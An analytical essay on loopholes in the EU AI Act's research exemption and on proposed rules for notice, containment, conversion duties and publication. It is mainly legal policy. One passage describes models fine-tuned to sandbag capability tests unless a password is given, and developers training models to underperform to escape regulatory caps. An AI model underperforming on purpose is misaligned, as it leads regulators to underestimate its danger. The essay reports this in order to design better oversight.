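A right to inspect a developer's records achieves little if the records show only conduct that the law permits. *Red Teaming AI Policy*, by Rui-Jie Yew, Bill Marino and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, describes "avoision", which lies between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion. A firm engages in avoision when it complies with the letter of the AI Act but works against the Act's aims and benefits from doing so, for example through lower compliance costs.

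A firm can try to avoid or reduce its obligations under the Act in three ways. It can try to stay outside the Act's scope, for example by having an employee abroad act on an AI system's advice, so that the output is arguably not used in the EU. It can try to qualify for an exemption, such as the ones for research and open-source software. Or it can accept that the Act applies and aim for a less strictly regulated category.

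### Three ways to misuse research status

Yew and her co-authors describe three hypothetical tactics for the research exemption.

A company might claim the research exemption and keep its research closed. It might publish nothing, leave out the code and documentation that others need to repeat the work, or publish a method that requires specialised hardware only it owns. This deprives the public of knowledge, but Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act doesn't require publication, and secrecy doesn't make a harmless experiment dangerous.

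In the second tactic, a company uses research to hold on to talent and patents. Freedom to do open-ended research attracts good scientists, who then aren't available to start-ups or universities. The company also patents their results, until a newcomer would need licences for dozens of overlapping patents. Once competitors have given up, it turns the research into products and accepts the cost of regulation. This may well harm competition, but a company could do the same without any exemption, so competition law seems a better remedy than a narrower definition of research.

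The third tactic is deliberate inattention. Managers can label a project as research, knowing that some of its datasets or models will probably end up in a product, and avoid asking whether they have. This is possible because the same team may work on both research and products, and large companies struggle to track where their data came from. It is the hardest tactic to legislate against, because nobody has to lie and there may be no single decision to investigate.

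Yew and colleagues recommend that lawmakers confirm the Act still covers an AI system when a firm adds a human or simple software around it. They also want independent assessors to check risks that firms now assess themselves, and technical standards to include criteria that keep the exemptions to their intended purpose. Standards are a doubtful tool for the research exemption, because they set out how to meet the Act's requirements and can't change whom the Act covers. Yew and colleagues' detailed suggestions about exemptions concern open-source licences, so they don't define research.

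### Deciding which work qualifies

A regulator can test research purpose objectively by examining what a project does, as the International Court of Justice did with Japan's whaling. A law could require a dated plan that states the research question, the method, the partners and what each partner may do with the results. The regulator would then compare the plan with the number of users, the length of the project and the uses of its output. Meszaros and colleagues ask for more transparency about private partners, which such a plan would provide. The plan would also let a university disclose an industrial partner without losing the exemption.

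Researchers would have to write the plan when they know least about their project. Meszaros and colleagues point out that even honest researchers often can't tell whether their work will have applications. Researchers should therefore be able to amend the plan, with each change taking effect from the date it is made. A well-advised company could still write a convincing plan, so the test is better for ruling out projects, such as those with paying customers, than for proving that a project is science.

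An exemption can also cap scale or capability, like the compute thresholds in American state laws or the one-tonne limit in EU chemicals law. Small teams can then quickly tell whether they qualify. But *Red Teaming AI Policy* warns that a developer could spread training across many devices, some of them beyond its control, and then plausibly say it doesn't know the total compute.

A cap on capability is tied more closely to the danger, but developers can manipulate that too. They might report only the tests on which a model does poorly, or train it to underperform. Yew and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to score differently when the prompt contained a password, so a regulator without the password would have underestimated the models' capability.

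A small model can do serious harm, so a size cap is more useful for deciding who must meet extra conditions than for deciding who is exempt. Most researchers would then not face rules written for frontier companies.

### Conditions while the work is exempt

An AI law could make the exemption depend on containment, as chemicals law does. For a résumé-ranking model, it might be enough that nobody uses the rankings on current applicants. An agent that can break into computers would need an isolated network, logged access and no real passwords. Harshvardhan Pandit has suggested one such condition, that regulators limit an unsafe model's internet access.

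Secure facilities are expensive, and a list of approved users tends to exclude independent researchers, so the conditions should depend on how much harm the system could do. Lawmakers also have to decide what happens when containment fails. If every failure ended the exemption, laboratories would have a strong reason to hide failures. A better rule would let a laboratory keep its exemption if it took suitable precautions and reported the failure promptly, and would let the regulator pause the experiment.

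Chemicals law also uses notice and expiry dates. The regulator learns from a notice that a project exists and who has access to the work. When an exemption expires, the developer must renew it, meet the ordinary duties or stop. Chemicals law normally allows five years, which would cover several generations of AI models, so yearly renewal would suit a frontier company better, though a hospital study may need longer.

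Notices can reveal unpublished ideas, so the regulator would have to keep them confidential. It would also need time to read them, and if every doctoral student sent one, it could easily miss the few that mattered. Requiring notice therefore makes sense only for work that exceeds a cap or could affect people.

Some duties can continue throughout the exempt period. The AI Act already keeps data protection and other EU law in force during research. Security and incident reporting duties are worth adding because they address harm that can occur before release, such as the theft of a model's weights. The FRONTIER Act's proposed duty to report any loss of control is one example.

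A broad duty to report failures could discourage the most useful safety tests, because they are meant to make a model fail. Lawmakers can reduce this risk by exempting failures that stay inside the test environment. If an agent reaches another organisation's computers, the developer should have to report it, even if the project was research.

### Duties at the point of conversion

A conversion duty applies to whoever first puts exempt work to a non-exempt use. Article 25 of the AI Act partly takes this approach by assigning a provider's duties to anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives another system a high-risk purpose. Wernick and Meding conclude that the original provider is not liable for the consequences of those changes.

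Yew and colleagues identify two ways around Article 25. A provider can describe its system's intended purpose so narrowly that most customers change the purpose and inherit the provider's duties. Further training might count as a substantial modification, so a customer can steer the system with written instructions instead, though the effect on the people concerned may be the same.

A conversion duty can avoid both problems if it depends on how the work is used rather than on technique. It could apply to anyone who supplies exempt work for a non-research purpose, relies on it in ordinary operations, or uses its output in a decision about a person. The duty would cover a company that downloads a university's hiring model and sells it unchanged, and an AI company that uses an unreleased model to screen its own job applicants. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* lists human resources and legal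 departments among the possible users of internal models.

The duty should apply regardless of what anyone knew. Otherwise, a company could avoid it by deliberately keeping its product team ignorant of where a model came from. Being responsible either way gives the company a reason to make someone check and sign for each dataset or model that moves from research into a product. This adds bureaucracy, mostly for companies that do both research and product development.

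The duty should also look only forward, so that the research stays exempt and the new use must comply from its first day.

A good draft would meet Bizzaro and Napolitano's objection about tracing a trained model back to its origin by separating what a company can test from what it can learn only from records. The company selling the hiring model could test it on pairs of résumés that differ only in the applicant's name and measure the difference in ranking, even if the student who trained the model had left the university. The company couldn't learn from any such test whether the applicants in the training data had agreed to the use of their résumés. If it can't establish from records that they had, it may have to use another model.

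The right rule is less clear when a research model helps build a product, for example by writing training data. If such help always ended the research model's exemption, very little corporate research would remain exempt. A reasonable compromise is to put the duties on the product and require its records to name the research model. The research model would lose its exemption once staff relied on it as an everyday tool.

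The European Commission may answer some of these questions. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, a Cypriot site's copy of a Commission list, says the Commission plans guidelines on responsibilities along the AI value chain and on substantial modification.

Conversion duties work much better with provenance records. The Data Provenance Initiative's audits showed that hosting sites often lose or misstate a dataset's licence. Each dataset or model could come with a short file listing its sources, licences, parent models, tests and known faults. The file could include a digital fingerprint, a code calculated from the data, so that recipients could check whether the record described their version.

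A file documenting the research takes little time to write while the team still remembers the details, and far more a few years later. Developers can also easily discard it, as many did with the licence terms of MS-Celeb-1M. The law can give companies a reason to keep the file by requiring more tests from anyone who sells a product without it. Companies would then prefer documented research, and universities that want their work to have an effect would have a reason to supply it.

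### Publication as a condition and as a protected activity

*Red Teaming AI Policy* quotes Liane Colonna, who thinks it would be "inequitable" for organisations to claim the research exemption and keep their results from the public. A law could require anyone who relies on the exemption to publish their question, method and results within a year of finishing, in enough detail for others to repeat the work. This would answer her objection and give outsiders some evidence that the research took place.

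A publication requirement would not make the research safer, and a company could comply by publishing something trivial. The requirement also suits only exemptions for science. A company that relies on the pre-market exclusion while it develops a product has made no promise to its competitors, and the public can examine the product later.

Researchers who publish a model may lose their exemption by releasing it. Bizzaro and Napolitano call for "predictable safe harbors", meaning conditions that guarantee protection to anyone who meets them. Wernick and Meding want the EU to amend the AI Act or issue an authoritative interpretation to clarify when academic publication triggers duties and whether a disclaimer or research-only licence can limit them.

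Wernick and Meding suggest labelling research releases "pre-compliant research publications" to warn users that nobody has approved them as products. They would give researchers who do have to comply with the EU AI Act the same privileges as small companies, such as simpler technical documentation. They accept that a stated research purpose gives no protection if a system poses obvious risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

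Deciding who counts as academic is hard because many papers have authors from both universities and companies. The release itself is easier to judge. A safe harbour could cover anyone who publishes a model free of charge with a research paper, sells no related licence or service, and doesn't promote the model to ordinary users. It would then cover a small model that a company's laboratory built to study deception, but not a free version of the company's chatbot. A determined user could still ignore a research-only label, but that user would then be legally responsible instead of the researcher.

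### Three drafts and four cases

Suppose a law requires developers to assess risks, document their data and monitor how people use their products. Its drafters are considering three research exemptions.

The purpose-only draft reads: "These duties do not apply to AI systems, models or datasets that people create and use solely for scientific research."

The size-only draft reads: "These duties apply only to people who train or use a model that took more than 10^26 operations to train."

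The layered draft has six clauses:

1. Research. Anyone may build, test and study an AI system, model or dataset without meeting the product duties, even if they hope to sell the result.
2. Limits. The exemption does not cover supplying the work for non-research use, relying on it in ordinary operations, or using its output in a decision about a person. Tests that could affect people need approval and consent.
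3. Protection. Researchers must secure the work in proportion to the harm it could do. They must report within 72 hours any incident that reaches an outside person or computer system.
4. Notice. Anyone working with an unreleased model above 10^26 operations, or with one that has a listed dangerous ability, must notify the regulator, name those with access and renew the notice every year.
5. Publication. Researchers may publish exempt work free of charge with a research paper if they sell no related service, attach a provenance record and first check for the listed dangerous abilities. If the work contains or links to personal data, they must handle requests for removal.
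6. Conversion. Whoever first goes beyond the limits in clause 2 must meet the duties for that use before it begins. They may not assume they have permission to use data whose source they cannot establish.

In the first case, a student publishes a hiring classifier with a thesis and writes that employers may one day find it useful. A software company then sells a product built on the classifier. In the second case, a hospital and a company run a sepsis model on live patient records without showing doctors its warnings, and they hope to sell the model later.

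The third case is a frontier company that trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and never releases it. Its engineers use the model every day to design the next one. The last case is a non-profit that publishes links to billions of pictures for research. A company uses them to train a commercial image generator with 10^23 operations.

| Case | Purpose only | Size only | Layered |
|---|---|---|---|
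| Student's hiring classifier | WRONG BURDEN: the student's hope that employers will use it counts as a second purpose | WRONG EXEMPTION: the company can sell the hiring tool without any duties | The student attaches a short record, and the company takes on the product duties |
| Hospital's silent trial | WRONG BURDEN: the plan to sell the model brings in the product duties before anyone knows whether it works | WRONG EXEMPTION: the hospital has no duties even after doctors start to see the warnings | The silent stage is exempt if the hospital keeps it secure, and showing the warnings requires an approved test |
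| Frontier company's internal model | WRONG EXEMPTION: the company can describe all its AI development as science | WRONG BURDEN: the duties rightly cover daily use, but also a harmless experiment on how the model works | Experiments require notice and security, and daily use brings in the duties. POSSIBLE WRONG EXEMPTION: the company may call daily use an evaluation |
| Non-profit's scraped dataset | WRONG EXEMPTION: the non-profit can publish without keeping a record or removing anyone's picture | WRONG EXEMPTION: neither the non-profit nor the company selling the image generator has any duties | The non-profit keeps a record and handles removals, and the company must justify its own use. POSSIBLE WRONG BURDEN: a few volunteers may be unable to handle the requests |

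The purpose-only draft penalises the student for being candid and rewards the frontier company for describing its work carefully. The size-only draft is easy to apply, but the harm in three of the four cases has little to do with size. The layered draft does best, but the test favours it because its clauses address problems that these cases illustrate. It would do worse with a small virus-design model if the regulator's list of dangerous abilities was out of date.

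The line between studying a model and relying on it would also cause disputes. A regulator could ask what would happen if the company withdrew the model for a week. If only experiments on that model would stop, staff are probably still just studying it. If work on other models would slow down, staff are using it as a tool.

The hospital case also needs an emergency exception. An engineer who checks the hidden predictions might notice that a patient is in immediate danger. Under clause 2, telling the doctor would count as using the output in a decision about a person. The law should allow the engineer to tell the doctor and require the hospital to record it, because a research rule should not oblige anyone to stay silent about such a danger.

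### What a wrong burden costs

The main published cost estimate for high-risk systems comes from CEPS, a think tank that led a cost study for the European Commission before the Act became law. It covers a quality management system, the written procedures a provider uses to control design, testing and monitoring. *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (CEPS, 2021) estimates that creating one from scratch would cost between €193,000 and €330,000, and maintaining it another €71,400 a year.

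If the student's laboratory had to do this and maintain the system for three years, it would pay between €407,200 and €544,200. The same money would fund a doctoral researcher for about six to eight years, assuming one costs the laboratory €70,000 a year. A laboratory in that position would almost certainly not publish the model.

CEPS published its figures partly to correct a higher-profile claim. *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years*, Mueller's press release for the Center for Data Innovation, put the cost for a typical small or medium-sized firm with a high-risk system at up to €400,000. CEPS thinks the Center got this figure by adding a year's maintenance to the highest set-up cost. A firm pays the full amount only if it has no quality management system, and once it sets one up, it can use it for later products.

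CEPS also objected to the Center's use of another estimate, that compliance adds 17 percent to the cost of an AI system. That figure applies only to high-risk systems, which CEPS assumed were 10 percent of the total, and only if the firm doesn't already meet any of the requirements. *Red Teaming AI Policy* repeats both the €400,000 and the 17 percent as upper limits, without these qualifications.

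The correction is less reassuring for a university than for a company. A laboratory that publishes one model probably has no quality management system and no later products to spread the cost over. But the estimates are for companies and an early version of the Act, and a university could share one system among its departments. The Commission also plans guidance on a simplified system for smaller companies, which would help universities if lawmakers adopted Wernick and Meding's proposal to treat researchers like those companies.

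Frontier companies can absorb such costs much more easily. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that rules then under discussion for general-purpose models would cost between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the capital needed to build one. It made cautious assumptions, including five full-time staff for three months on San Francisco salaries and a second outside evaluation after the model failed the first. For a model that cost €50 million, the highest estimate is €670,000. That is more than the student's laboratory would pay, but it would hardly stop a project of that size.

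These estimates measure only one kind of mistake. They leave out the harm from wrongly granted exemptions, which doesn't appear in compliance budgets. That harm falls on people such as rejected job applicants, who may never learn that a model ranked them.

### Complexity, dangerous openness and closed laboratories

The layered draft is much longer than the other two. It would add six clauses, each with its own guidance, when small organisations already struggle with the amount of regulation. KIBV (2026), a German AI industry association, cites a small legal technology company that faces about 1,000 pages of rules.

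Most researchers would need only part of the draft, however. A student who keeps a hiring model in the laboratory needs to know only the first three clauses, and publishing the model adds a record and a quick check. A short exemption can also be hard to interpret. Article 2(6) is a single sentence, yet lawyers disagree about nearly every phrase in it. The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus* warns that several amendments meant to simplify EU digital law could instead increase uncertainty and create loopholes.

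People would still argue about terms such as "ordinary operations". The regulator could give researchers a binding answer within 30 days, which would cost public money but save each laboratory from paying for its own legal opinion.

A more serious drawback of rewarding openness is that a dangerous model can't be withdrawn once it is published. The best answer is to require researchers to publish their findings but leave the release of weights optional. The layered draft also requires them to check for dangerous abilities before publishing. A company could then exaggerate the danger to keep ordinary research secret, so an independent reviewer should confirm any claim that results are too dangerous to publish.

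That doesn't fully solve the problem. A detailed method for training a virus-design model could be almost as dangerous as the model itself. A harmless release can also become dangerous later if other people combine it with better tools, which no check before publication can rule out.

The layered draft is weakest where regulators can't see inside laboratories. A company decides whether to send a notice, writes its own access records and is the first to know when staff begin to rely on a model. Yew and colleagues recommend independent assessors, who would help if the company didn't choose and pay them. Lawmakers could also allow unannounced inspections, protect employees who report violations and punish false records more severely than honest mistakes.

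Conversion duties give the regulator another way to find undeclared research models. A company that releases a product would have to name the research models and datasets behind it, and gaps in those records might reveal a model it had not declared. For a model that never contributes to a product, the regulator would depend mainly on employees willing to report it.
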